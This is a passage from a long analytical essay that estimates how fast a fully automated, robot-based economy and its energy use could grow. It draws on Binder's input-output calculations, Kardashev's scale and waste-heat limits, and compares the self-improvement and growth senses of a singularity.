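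Their other estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. If it works three shifts and is twice as productive as an average labourer on $40,000 a year, its work is worth $240,000 a year, and it pays for itself in five months. But a rapidly growing robot industry would have to build new factories instead of renting existing ones, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Using cheap AI labour to build the robots then lowers it to about a year.

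This method values a robot's work at a human wage, which would fall as robots multiplied. The factory estimate mostly avoids this circularity, and Davidson and Hadshar give it more weight. For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build larger structures. Smaller things generally reproduce faster, so Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate a speed limit. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Both animals have brains, which suggests that fast reproduction is compatible with fairly complex behaviour. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. The comparison leaves out some of the work robots would have to do, such as smelting metal, because flies and rats eat ready-made organic molecules.

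### How the doubling time could shrink

Davidson and Hadshar argue that growth accelerates because robots become cheaper as people and machines gain experience in making them. If a robot takes half as much effort to build, the same stock of robots can double twice as fast. They found no trustworthy data on how quickly robot costs fall with experience, so they looked at other industries. Across the American economy, production has to double three times before costs halve. They expect robot costs to halve after one to five doublings of production.

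Growth differs greatly across this range. If the growth rate doubles after every n doublings of the stock, the exponent p is 1 + 1/n, so growth is faster than exponential for any positive n. The table starts with a doubling time of one year and halves it after every n doublings.

| Doublings of the stock before its growth rate doubles | Exponent p | Time until the stock doubles in under six days | Growth of the stock by then |
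|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 64-fold |
| 3 | 1.33 | 5.9 years | 260,000-fold |
| 5 | 1.2 | 9.8 years | A billion-fold |

Davidson and Hadshar mention a quick calculation in which the robots' doubling time falls below a day before they run out of room on Earth. That can't be right at the slow end of their range unless the robots are very small. Starting from a million robots, a billion-fold increase would put about seven on every square metre of land, and the population would still take almost six days to double.

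### Binder's calculation

Binder starts from records of what industries buy. In the 1930s, the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables, which show how much each industry needs from every other. Aluminium makers need electricity and ore, for example, and aircraft makers need aluminium. In 1945 he used the tables to project America's steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The American tables for 2017 cover about 400 industries, and companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds.

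From these, Binder calculates the *Von Neumann growth rate*, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. In simplified notation, it is the g that solves

x = Mx + Wx + gKx.

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. For each unit of output, M gives the materials used up, W the equipment worn out and K the capital required. All output goes into materials, replacements or new capacity, so people consume nothing. Suppose an economy makes a single product, and each dollar of yearly output uses up 30 cents of materials, wears out 10 cents of equipment and requires a dollar of capital. Then 1 = 0.3 + 0.1 + g, so g is 0.6, as in the example with 100 units of equipment.

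The real tables give almost the same rate, 0.61 a year, if labour is free and factories keep their present hours. Binder then assumes longer hours and adds one cost at a time.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time if plants run day and night with realistic stoppages | Doubling time if plants never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| The cost of robots and computers | 0.9 years | 0.55 years |
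| More expensive mining and fuel | 1 year | 0.6 years |
| Construction delays | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| People consuming part of the output | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

Each row of the table includes the costs in the rows above it. Binder assumes that AI and robots can do every job, that technology otherwise stays as it is, and that the economy has already shifted to the mix of industries that grows fastest. In that mix, machinery rises from 1% of American output today to 17%, and construction rises from 5% to almost 20%. Making robots and running data centres together take up only 2%. Binder prices a robot at $30,000. If it worked around the clock and earned $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in about six weeks.

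In the series, making robots ten times as expensive and requiring ten times as much computing lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years. Growth would still be extremely fast, but his essay plays down the difference by describing the effect of a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computer chips as insignificant.

A doubling time of 1.2 years means growth of about 80% a year, compared with about 3% today. That would easily count as a singularity in the growth sense, though it is only an extreme case of the permanent increase in the growth rate that Trammell and Korinek describe.

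### Getting there from today's economy

An economy that mostly produces consumer goods and services can't start doubling every year, because it makes too few of the machines that make machines. Binder models the fastest transition to the high-growth mix of industries, holding people's consumption at its present level. In the model, machinery and metals double within months. Electricity and other utilities, which are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of capital, are the slowest of the essential industries.

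If plants keep their present hours, utilities take 4.3 years to double their output. Running plants around the clock cuts that to 2.4 years, but construction delays and a more realistic savings rate raise it to between four and five years. With half of all output reinvested and an average delay of six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second only 2.3. The number of robots grows from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

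These times start from full automation, so they don't include the years that companies might need to develop the robots and learn to use them. But an economy that had been automating gradually would already have built some of the machinery it needed.

### Old methods, short-lived equipment and solar power

Companies choose production methods to save labour, so those methods would not suit an economy where labour was almost free. Binder recalculates the growth rate without offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. He also assumes cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because making a machine last thirty years is wasteful if the economy will be a thousand times bigger in ten or fifteen. Finally, he lets industries return to methods from as far back as 1947, when a steel mill employed more people and used less capital per ton.

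With both changes, his central estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. With machines doing the work, the American economy of 1947 could have copied itself more than twice as fast as today's could. Seven decades of progress have made workers more productive by giving them more equipment, all of which has to be reproduced.

In a comment on the series, the engineer who wrote *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* reports getting a doubling time of about five weeks by making most things a fifth of their usual size, since many industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale. Such an economy would at first produce goods too small for people to use, so he would have part of it build full-sized equipment later.

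Binder looks at energy to find out how much faster industry could grow with advanced technology. A power system's *energy payback time* is how long it takes to generate the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days, and a stock of such panels can't grow faster than 10% a day.

With today's solar technology, the energy payback time is about 1.6 years, including the factories and supply chains behind the panels. An all-solar economy could therefore not double in less than 13 months, even if energy were the only constraint. Most of a panel's mass helps it survive 25 years outdoors. Binder and an AI model designed a much lighter system, including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, that would last one year. Its energy payback time would be about ten days, and its doubling time about 16 days after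 allowing for factories and processing delays.

Nobody has built this system, and it relies on a type of solar cell that manufacturers don't yet produce on a large scale. Binder's analysis shows only that energy wouldn't prevent the economy from doubling in weeks. He admits that robots, vehicles and computer chips need much longer supply chains and might be harder to reproduce quickly. The machines that print the most advanced chips are a likely bottleneck, since very few companies can make their parts.

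### Minerals, energy and permits

Scarce minerals are less of a problem than they might seem, because mining is only about 1% of output. As miners turn to poorer ores, Binder expects the capital they need per ton of copper, nickel, lead or zinc to double or triple over the first several doublings of the economy. Together, these increases lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year. Some rarer elements would run short sooner. His solar design would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, a few doublings of present world power use, though seawater contains more iodine and other designs might do without caesium.

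Oil is a bigger problem, because building four times today's capital stock would use up most of the remaining reserves, and burning enough coal to replace it would be catastrophic for the climate. If the economy ran on solar power and batteries instead, at the costs Binder expects for 2030, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.45 a year before accounting for construction delays. His summary, which allows for the change of fuel by doubling the capital needed for mining, gives a much smaller drop. For an economy that stops using fossil fuels without better technology, a doubling time of about two years is more believable than one of about a year.

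The energy needed to make today's solar panels would keep a self-copying factory from doubling in days or weeks, but it would be little obstacle to a doubling time of two years. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* had objected that this energy requirement would make doubling slower than Davidson and Hadshar thought.

Permits could slow growth a lot, but it would still be much faster than today's. In the example with 100 units of equipment, if owners had to wait five years for a permit before using each finished machine, the stock would double about every 3.8 years. With a ten-year wait, it would double about every 5.9 years. At today's growth rate, the world economy doubles about every 23 years.

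But a government can also ban construction, and the model can represent regulation only as delay. Forethought's summary of an interview with Binder describes yearly doubling as the result even under heavy regulation, while the estimate of four to eight months assumes that AI eliminates regulatory delay entirely. Binder argues that a ban wouldn't last, because the builders would move to the next state or country, and a country with a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year would have four times the production of its rivals. He may be underestimating how long people will turn down money, since many rich cities have restricted new housing for decades even though building more would have been very profitable.

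### Work that machines can't do

If some essential tasks still needed people, the number of people able to do them would eventually limit output. Binder argues that workers who lose other jobs could take on these tasks. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers, because everyone could move to those tasks. He expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

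Twentyfold growth takes a little over four doublings, so at Binder's pace it would last about five years. His reply also assumes that the other nineteen tasks are already automated and that a former accountant can do whatever is left. The economists Jones and Tonetti model gradual automation of both goods production and research. They find that growth accelerates, but remarkably slowly, because the tasks people still do are "weak links" that hold back everything else. In an earlier version of their paper, output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060.

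The economist Brian Albrecht criticises the assumption that AI will eventually be a perfect substitute for human labour. In *You are not a horse*, he accepts that if it were, any cost advantage would lead to complete automation, but he says the argument depends entirely on that assumption. Supporting it would require showing how close a substitute AI is now and what it would take to make it closer. Input-output tables can't show this, because they describe what factories need, not what robots can do.

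Even very capable machines might not be enough for rapid growth. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an interview with the AI forecasters Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, includes the argument that the Industrial Revolution depended on simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities, as well as on more horsepower. An economy full of robots would likewise need new rules on ownership and liability, and new ways to plan production. These changes would probably take longer than building a factory.

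### Whether anyone would want so much

Although a household doesn't need a new car every other day, Binder argues that demand need not rule out an economy that doubles every year, because giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At one doubling a year, the economy would reach that level a little over three years after completing its transition.

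After that, growth would depend on what the owners of the machines wanted. They might want new kinds of goods, or they might keep reinvesting so that rival companies and countries couldn't overtake them. An arms race could use almost any amount of steel. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting only half its output would still double every 20 months, as would its consumption. The tables can't show whether people would choose to reinvest that much. If owners decided they had enough, growth could stop with plenty of ore and sunlight left.

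### Why most economists expect so much less

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu, who shared that year's Nobel prize in economics, estimated that AI would raise American output by only about 1% over a decade. He calculated that companies could profitably hand a little under 5% of the economy's tasks to AI in that time, then multiplied this share by the average cost saving.

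Binder objects that this essentially freezes AI's abilities at their 2023 level for ten years. He argues that a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation won't happen. He is right, because Acemoglu assumes that one task in twenty is automated and Binder assumes that every task is, so their results don't contradict each other. But this means Binder's results also depend on his assumption about automation. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder, and the person who posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum remarked that Binder's analyses establish that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is.

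In their 2023 review, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu examined the arguments for and against AI making the world economy grow by roughly 30% a year, about ten times its current rate. They considered nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that such growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it was not justified. Binder's work has since made physical bottlenecks look less serious, but the intensity of regulation and the pace of automation are still as uncertain as before.

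### Where things stand

World output has recently grown by a little over 3% a year. The International Energy Agency recorded a 2.2% rise in energy demand in 2024. At that rate, energy use doubles in about 32 years. Neither growth rate is unusual for the past half-century.

Data centres are growing much faster. Their electricity use rose 17%, from about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 485 in 2025. At that rate, it would double in four and a half years. But they use less than 2% of the world's electricity, and the growth doesn't come from machines reproducing themselves. Customers and investors pay for the buildings, human electricians wire them, and the AI inside doesn't manufacture transformers or turbines.

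Robots are also becoming cheaper and more capable. According to Binder, the Chinese manufacturer Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. AI-controlled arms can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, 9% more than the year before, but factories installed no more new robots that year than in 2022.

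The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to assemble robots for many years. But people still maintain its production lines and make the chips and steel its suppliers provide, so Fanuc can't double its output without more human labour somewhere in the supply chain. In Binder's model, machinery and metals double within months of full automation across the economy, while electricity takes years. The earliest sign would therefore be a surge in the output of machine tools without a matching increase in the number of people making them, and energy statistics would show the change later.

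## How far energy growth could go

An industry that doubled every year would soon need more energy than its planet could supply and produce more heat than it could shed. Because power has a natural unit, we can calculate how many doublings are left with simple arithmetic.

### Kardashev's scale

In 1964, the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev devised the usual scale for ranking civilisations by energy use, while working out which alien civilisations people might be able to detect. Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014) reprints his three types. A Type I civilisation uses about as much power as humanity did in 1964, 4 × 10¹² watts. Type II harnesses the energy of its own star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Type III commands energy on the scale of its galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts. By Kardashev's definition, humanity was already Type I, though popular accounts often describe Type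 I as using all the energy that reaches a planet.

The steps between the types are enormous, and Roman numerals can't express fractions of them. They also have no zero, which Ćirković (2016) thinks the scale needs for societies without technology. In 1973, the American astronomer Carl Sagan suggested decimals, with 1.0 at 10¹⁶ watts and each further tenth standing for ten times as much power. Later writers turned his examples into what most people now call Sagan's formula:

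K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

P is power in watts and K is the position on the scale. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (600 × 10¹⁸ joules), 1.7% more than in 2024. That is an average of about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, or 19 terawatts, which gives a K of 0.73.

### Counting the doublings

The sunlight that reaches Earth carries about 9,200 times as much power as people use, so energy use would have to double about 13 times to match it. The Sun's whole output is about 20 trillion times present use, or about 44 doublings.

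In *Limits to economic growth*, Murphy converts doublings into years by assuming that energy use grows by 2.3% a year, which doubles it about every 30 years. He chose that rate because it gives a tenfold increase every century, and it is close to the historical rate. The Energy Institute reports a sixfold rise over 75 years, or 2.4% a year. The last column of the table uses one doubling a year, roughly the pace Binder thinks a fully automated economy could reach.

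| Level | Watts | K | Doublings from 2025 | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One watt of waste heat per square metre of Earth | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 0.87 | 4.7 | 145 | 5 |
| Sagan's Type 1.0 | 10¹⁶ | 1.00 | 9 | 275 | 9 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.12 | 13 | 400 | 13 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.06 | 44 | 1,350 | 44 |

An error in the figure for present energy use would hardly change these results. If people used twice as much energy as estimated, every level would be only one doubling closer. The growth rate matters far more. At the 1.7% recorded in 2025, energy use would take about 540 years, instead of 400, to match the sunlight reaching Earth.

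### Musk's fraction of the Sun

In February, Ma reported Musk's statement that humanity uses "much less than a billionth" of the Sun's power. This is correct but very cautious, because the share is about one part in 20 trillion. A billionth of the Sun's output would be 20,000 times present use and more than twice all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Elon Musk made a similar comparison when his rocket company SpaceX merged with xAI, as reported in TechRadar's *Elon Musk says a sentient sun built from a million satellites*. He wrote that harnessing a millionth of the Sun's energy would mean using over a million times as much energy as civilisation uses now, though the actual multiple is about 20 million.

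Earth intercepts less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so capturing a larger share requires collectors in space. This is Musk's long-term reason for moving growth there. "You can't scale very much on Earth," he told Patel.

Musk also gives reasons for moving AI into orbit soon. Ma (2026), in *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*, reports his claims that solar panels are five times as effective in orbit and need less glass, and that permits and a turbine shortage hold back power plants on the ground. Musk expected space to become the cheapest place for AI within three years. He predicted that within five years SpaceX would launch more AI capacity annually than the total then running on Earth. He estimated this would take about 10,000 launches a year, compared with SpaceX's annual record of 165.

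Earth receives enough sunlight that no one needs to go to space for more this decade. Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), an earlier post by Murphy, calculates that panels with 20% efficiency on all the world's land would deliver about 7,000 terawatts. Covering a tenth of the land would supply 37 times present use, enough for five doublings. Musk's timetable therefore depends on the costs of launching and building, which the Sun's total output doesn't determine.

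He accepts that the larger goal needs industry beyond Earth. According to Business Today, he said in June that using a millionth of the Sun's power would mean making panels and radiators on the Moon and launching them into deep space with a mass driver, a kind of electromagnetic catapult. To capture that much power at Earth's distance from the Sun, even perfectly efficient panels would need about 550 times the Earth's surface area.

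### Heat is the first limit

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whatever they use it for. Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and has to become warmer to radiate more. So far the effect is tiny. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the planet's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air. They estimate the warming by balancing the heat that comes in against the heat the surface radiates:

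ΔT / T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^¼ − 1

T₀ is the present average temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C), ΔT is the warming and Q is the waste heat per square metre. S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the fraction of that sunlight Earth reflects, about 0.3.

At one watt per square metre, about 27 times present use, the equation gives a warming of 0.3 °C. This is probably a little low, because for 1.2 watts the equation gives 0.36 °C, while detailed climate simulations of industrial regions gave about 0.5 °C. People could live with that much warming, so one watt is only the point where waste heat begins to matter globally.

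Another four or five doublings would be dangerous. At 10¹⁶ watts, waste heat would be about 20 watts per square metre and warming would be close to 6 °C. Balbi and Lingam use six degrees as one of their danger thresholds because a modelling study found that rapid warming of that size might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. A civilisation that reached Sagan's Type 1.0 on Earth with nuclear power would therefore risk destroying much of the life on the planet.

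Their other threshold is a warming of 42 °C, at which the planet could start losing its water to space. By their equation, this would happen after about 12 doublings of energy use, or 370 years at 2.3% growth. Murphy uses a similar calculation and finds the surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. If energy use doubled every year, the oceans would be at risk in about 12 years.

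Balbi and Lingam calculate that a civilisation on an Earth-like planet would make it uninhabitable at a K of only 0.85 to 0.9, which is inconsistent with their other results. A K of 0.9 means about two watts per square metre, which causes a warming of only 0.6 °C in their own equation. They seem to have entered the extra heat a planet can tolerate as a multiple of Earth's sunlight instead of in watts per square metre. Correcting the units raises the ceiling to about 1.2, which allows about a thousand times more power but still keeps a planet-bound civilisation close to Type 1.0, as they argue.

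Solar power on the ground postpones the heat problem. Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, so panels add heat only because they are darker than what they cover. With perfectly black panels, the extra heat is 30% of the power collected, compared with 100% for a nuclear reactor or for power beamed down from space. This allows fewer than two extra doublings of energy use for the same warming, and a planet entirely covered in such panels would be about 27 °C warmer. People could also shade the Earth from space or put reflective particles in the air, but this would reduce the sunlight reaching the panels.

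Economists have questioned whether growth will ever run into this limit. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025), from the University of Chicago, finds that, depending on which plausible assumptions are used, waste heat either constrains the economy within a few hundred years or never does. The outcome depends largely on how fast productivity rises, because a more productive economy needs less energy for the same output. In the model in *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run*, growth can continue only if people do something about the heat. Noahpinion, an economics blog that criticises Murphy on other points, accepts that energy use can't grow exponentially forever. The dispute matters for an economy growing by 2% or 3% a year but makes little difference to one that doubles every year, because slow gains in productivity can't offset that much growth in energy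 use.

### From Earth's sunlight to the Sun's

Solar power on Earth would reach its limit at the 13th doubling of energy use, when panels would capture all the sunlight that reaches the planet. A civilisation that put its collectors and factories in orbit around the Sun could double its energy use 31 more times and spread its waste heat over a far larger area. Astronomers call a complete shell or swarm of such collectors a Dyson sphere. Kardashev thought using the Sun's entire output was less remote than it sounds, because energy use growing by only 1% a year would reach that level in about 3,200 years.

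The Sun's output limits only solar energy, though, and a civilisation could use other fuels. Centauri Dreams notes that Kardashev's definition could describe either a civilisation that harnesses its star or one that merely uses as much energy as a star gives off. Fusing all the hydrogen in Jupiter, if that were possible, would supply the Sun's present output for about 75 million years. But if energy use kept doubling every year after reaching that output, the fuel would run out in about 25 years, extending growth only from the 44th doubling to roughly the 70th.

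### The speed of light

Without such a reserve, the doubling after the 44th would require the output of a second Sun within a year. The nearest star is more than four light years away and hundreds of times dimmer than the Sun, though two brighter stars close to it together give off about twice the Sun's light. Collectors sent out at the speed of light would reach those two after 4.4 years and could raise the total to about three Suns' output, but yearly doubling would require 21 by then.

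This shortfall gets worse with time. After t years, a civilisation can have spread no further than t light years, so the volume it occupies can grow no faster than t³. If stars are evenly spread, the same limit applies to its power. Growth proportional to t³ is slower than exponential and corresponds to p = ⅔ in the equation with Aᵖ.

The sphere doubles in volume when its radius grows by 26%. A civilisation that had been expanding for 100 years would need another 26 years to double again, and after 1,000 years it would need 260. Long before then its growth rate would have fallen below that of today's world economy.

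If its energy use grew by 2.3% a year, a civilisation could keep growing exponentially for some centuries after using the Sun's entire output, since it would have time to reach many other stars. Murphy extrapolates that it would need the output of all 100 billion stars in the Milky Way 1,100 years after it needed all of the Sun's. He points out that it could not reach them all in that time, because light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

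### What threshold to use

Exponential growth in energy use must therefore be temporary, and is probably the early part of an S-curve. On a standard S-curve with the Sun's output as its ceiling, the growth rate would stay within 10% of its initial value for the first 40 doublings, so people living through them would see little sign that growth would end.

In the growth sense, a singularity has to mean a limited period in which growth passes some stated threshold of speed or size, because acceleration cannot continue forever.

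One candidate threshold is growth above 30% a year, the rate Erdil and Besiroglu considered for economic output. Energy use would then double every 2.6 years. This is clearly outside past experience, since even squeezing all the growth of the past 75 years into a single decade would have meant growth of only 20% a year. The threshold has to apply to the world's total energy use, because individual sources can grow much faster. The Energy Institute reports that solar power grew by 30% in 2025, while total supply rose by 1.7%.

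It also needs a minimum duration, or a brief rebound after a disaster could qualify. A tenfold increase would be a reasonable requirement. That takes about nine years at 30% a year, or a little over three years at one doubling a year. The waste heat would still warm the Earth by only about 0.1 °C, so an economy could meet this requirement without leaving the planet.

The exact threshold of 30% is a convention. The imaginary economy that waits ten years for every permit doubles its equipment every 5.9 years, growing about 12% a year. If its energy use grew as fast, it would fall short of 30% despite growing around five times faster than world energy use has since 1950. A threshold of 10% would include it. Any threshold between 10% and 30% would separate an industrial explosion from ordinary growth, as long as people agree on it beforehand.

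A Kardashev level works less well as a threshold because it measures how much energy a civilization uses, not how fast that use is growing. At 2.3% a year, humanity would reach level 1.0 in 275 years without its energy use growing any faster than it does now. If energy use instead doubled every year for five years and then levelled off, it would grow 32-fold, but K would rise only from 0.73 to 0.88. The level is more useful for showing when growth has to move off the planet.

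### Whether efficiency spoils the measure

Energy use is a poor measure of progress if people learn to do more with less energy. Over the 75 years in which energy use rose sixfold, the world economy grew 14-fold, so each joule now supports more than twice as much output. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* reports that fossil fuels provide 86% of primary energy, but burning them wastes roughly two-thirds of that energy. An electric car uses less than a third as much energy as a petrol car. A country that replaced its engines and furnaces with electric machines could do much more useful work while its recorded energy use stayed flat.

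Efficiency savings in physical work soon run out. Murphy notes that electric motors are already 80–90% efficient and that the best lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit. If the world stopped wasting two-thirds of its energy, useful energy could triple with no increase in supply. That is about one and a half doublings, so if useful energy doubled every year, an industrial explosion could go unseen in energy supply figures for less than two years.

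Murphy goes further and argues that once energy use stops growing, economic growth must eventually stop too. Suppose half of all spending depends on physical resources, and that this spending stays flat while the economy grows tenfold every century. The physical share falls to 5% after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food and energy would then cost almost nothing, and he thinks one rich person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price. The arithmetic is right, but a falling share isn't absurd in itself. Food takes up most of a very poor household's budget and a small part of a rich one's, yet no one in rich countries has bought up the food supply.

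Growth in scientific discovery might not show up in energy figures at all. If AI software became thirty times more efficient in a year, laboratories could run thirty times as many AI researchers without using more electricity.

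## Whether one could happen without the other

A laboratory that runs thirty times as many AI researchers on the same electricity could be well into runaway self-improvement while energy use stays flat. We can test how far one singularity can happen without the other by applying both definitions to the same imaginary cases. Self-improvement counts only if each new system leaves people further behind, and growth counts only if it exceeds, say, 30% a year until there has been a tenfold increase.

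### Five imaginary cases

| Case | Self-improvement sense | Growth sense |
|---|---|---|
| Software improves a thousandfold on fixed hardware while the economy barely changes | Yes, if AI does it within months | No |
| Robots of a fixed, well-understood design double industry every year | No | Yes for materials and energy, but discovery need not speed up |
| Self-improvement races ahead for a year, then stops at a ceiling | Yes, until the ceiling | Not within that year |
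| AI improves slowly, but no human understands it | No | No |
| Emulated human minds double the economy within weeks or months | Depends on whether the emulations count as people | Yes |

A thousandfold improvement in software is about ten doublings. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 essay by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, puts the recent pace at three- to fourfold a year. At that pace, a thousandfold gain takes five or six years and continues a familiar trend. In Davidson and Houlden's median forecast, the same gain takes about three and a half months. If a proper review of a new system takes six months, the review of the first system would be unfinished when the last one arrived.

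It is harder to believe that the economy would stay flat. The same chips could now run a thousand times as many AI workers, and businesses would surely pay for some of their work. Output could stay flat for a few months if the company kept the system to itself, or if the system were good at AI research and little else, but neither condition is likely to last for years.

The robots are the opposite case. Doubling every year easily passes the growth threshold, but people can still follow what is happening because every new factory is a copy of the first and the software that steers the robots never changes.

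But copying factories requires no discoveries, so on a strict reading this case meets only half of the growth definition. It would meet the other half if the factories also built computers to run AI scientists of an equally fixed design that studied materials and diseases but never worked on AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* supports this version, because the paper's forecast of a century of progress in a decade doesn't depend on a software feedback loop.

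A burst of self-improvement can count as a singularity even if it hits a ceiling. Suppose a new system appears every month for a year, and a single team needs six months to review each one. By the end of the year, the team has finished two reviews and is ten systems behind. Once progress stops, it can skip to the latest system and finish in six months, so the ceiling has the same effect as a pause. The review would still end after the company had built the system and perhaps released it. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* treats some such limit as the normal end of the process, with only its timing in question. Industry would hardly have begun to respond within the year. In Binder's model, even a fully automated economy takes about four years to double for the first time.

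AI that advances slowly but that nobody understands meets neither definition. People would have lost one of the five abilities they need to keep track, but they could still test each new system, check much of its work and decide in time whether to continue. A country could also run its robot factories on AI that nobody understood, and it would then have explosive growth without runaway self-improvement.

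The last case comes from Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em*. An em, or emulation, is a computer model of a person's brain, made from a scan detailed enough that the model behaves as that person would. Engineers would need to know how to copy the brain's parts, but not how the brain works. Employers could then copy a trained worker for the price of the computer, so labour would grow as fast as factories could make computers. Hanson expects such an economy to double every month or so, perhaps faster. Monthly doubling would make it about 4,000 times larger in a year.

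Nobody in this economy needs to design a better mind, but the ems would presumably still improve the computers and emulation software they run on. If ems are a kind of AI, then AI is improving AI while biological humans fall far behind, but if ems are people, then some people are keeping up. Hanson expects a typical em to think about a thousand times as fast as a human, so it would experience about 83 years in the month or so the economy takes to double. Growth would therefore seem slower to ems than ours does to us, since our output doubles about every 23 years.

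Self-improvement and growth are logically independent. The thousandfold gain in software is an example of self-improvement without growth, and the robots, with AI scientists added to satisfy a strict reader, are an example of growth without self-improvement. Either could still be very unlikely to happen alone, depending on the causal links between them.

### Three loops that connect them

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe three feedback loops through which AI could produce more and better AI:

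- **Software.** AI finds better algorithms and training methods, so the same chips do more AI work.
- **Chip design.** AI designs chips that do more computing for the same money.
- **Chip production.** AI and robots build more chip factories, along with the power stations to run the chips.

Total AI work equals software efficiency times the power of each chip times the number of chips, so gains in the three loops multiply. If software becomes eight times as efficient, chips become four times as powerful and the number of chips doubles, AI work rises 64-fold.

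The feedback loops run at very different speeds. According to Forethought, AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while the computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years. New software can run as soon as it is ready, but a factory has to make chips from a new design before anyone can use them, and a new factory can take years to build.

The software loop alone can cause a singularity only in the self-improvement sense. Chip production involves both senses, because it lets AI make more AI and also requires steel, silicon and electricity. Data centres use less than 2% of the world's electricity. If their consumption doubled every year, within about six years they would use as much as the whole world does now, and the mining, construction and power industries would have to grow at a similar pace long before then.

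### Loops that are too weak alone

A feedback loop that would die out by itself might continue with help from another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips help programmers write software. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

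The toy laboratory in which progress slowed down shows how that is possible. Each doubling of its software efficiency took three times as much research as the last but only doubled the number of AI researchers. Progress would speed up if AI also designed the chips, even if each doubling of chip performance also took three times as much research as the last. Once software and chips had both doubled, four times as many AI researchers would have three times as much research to do, so the next round of doublings would take only three-quarters as long.

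The returns to research effort, r, are 0.63 for each loop, well below the threshold of 1, but in this example the threshold applies to their sum, 1.26. If the first round took a year, all the later ones would fit into another three. Real chip factories couldn't keep up with that schedule, and by Ord's theorem a minimum time for each round would prevent growth from reaching infinity in a finite time. Growth could still accelerate for several rounds first.

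Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and other sectors only 5% automated, the model reaches a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. That condition is far from certain, and people who doubt an intelligence explosion mostly doubt that the remaining tasks will be automated quickly. The simulation also depends on how fast ideas get harder to find, which researchers know only roughly.

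The result still makes low estimates of r less reassuring. An r of 0.8 for software would mean that self-improvement slows down on fixed hardware, but it might not slow down in an economy that is also making more and better chips. If the software and economic loops are each too weak to produce a singularity alone but strong enough together, the two singularities will happen together or not at all, even though each is conceivable without the other.

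### Which comes first

*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that much of the discussion focuses on an "intelligence explosion followed by an industrial explosion". Davidson and Hadshar expect the intelligence explosion to come first. They argue that AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work and takes place entirely on computers, which avoids many real-world difficulties. It also leaves documents, meeting notes and code that AI can learn from, whereas data on physical work are expensive to collect.

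The best argument that AI self-improvement could take off before industrial growth does is that software can be copied faster than machines can be built. Once a company has trained an AI that can do research, it can run millions of copies straight away. If engineers perfected a humanoid robot tomorrow, factories would still need years to build millions of them. In this account, industry catches up later and then speeds up AI again by supplying far more energy and computing power.

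This order is consistent with the view in Davidson and MacAskill's Forethought podcast that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. The software loop might start sooner but be more likely to die out than the industrial loop, which would be harder to stop.

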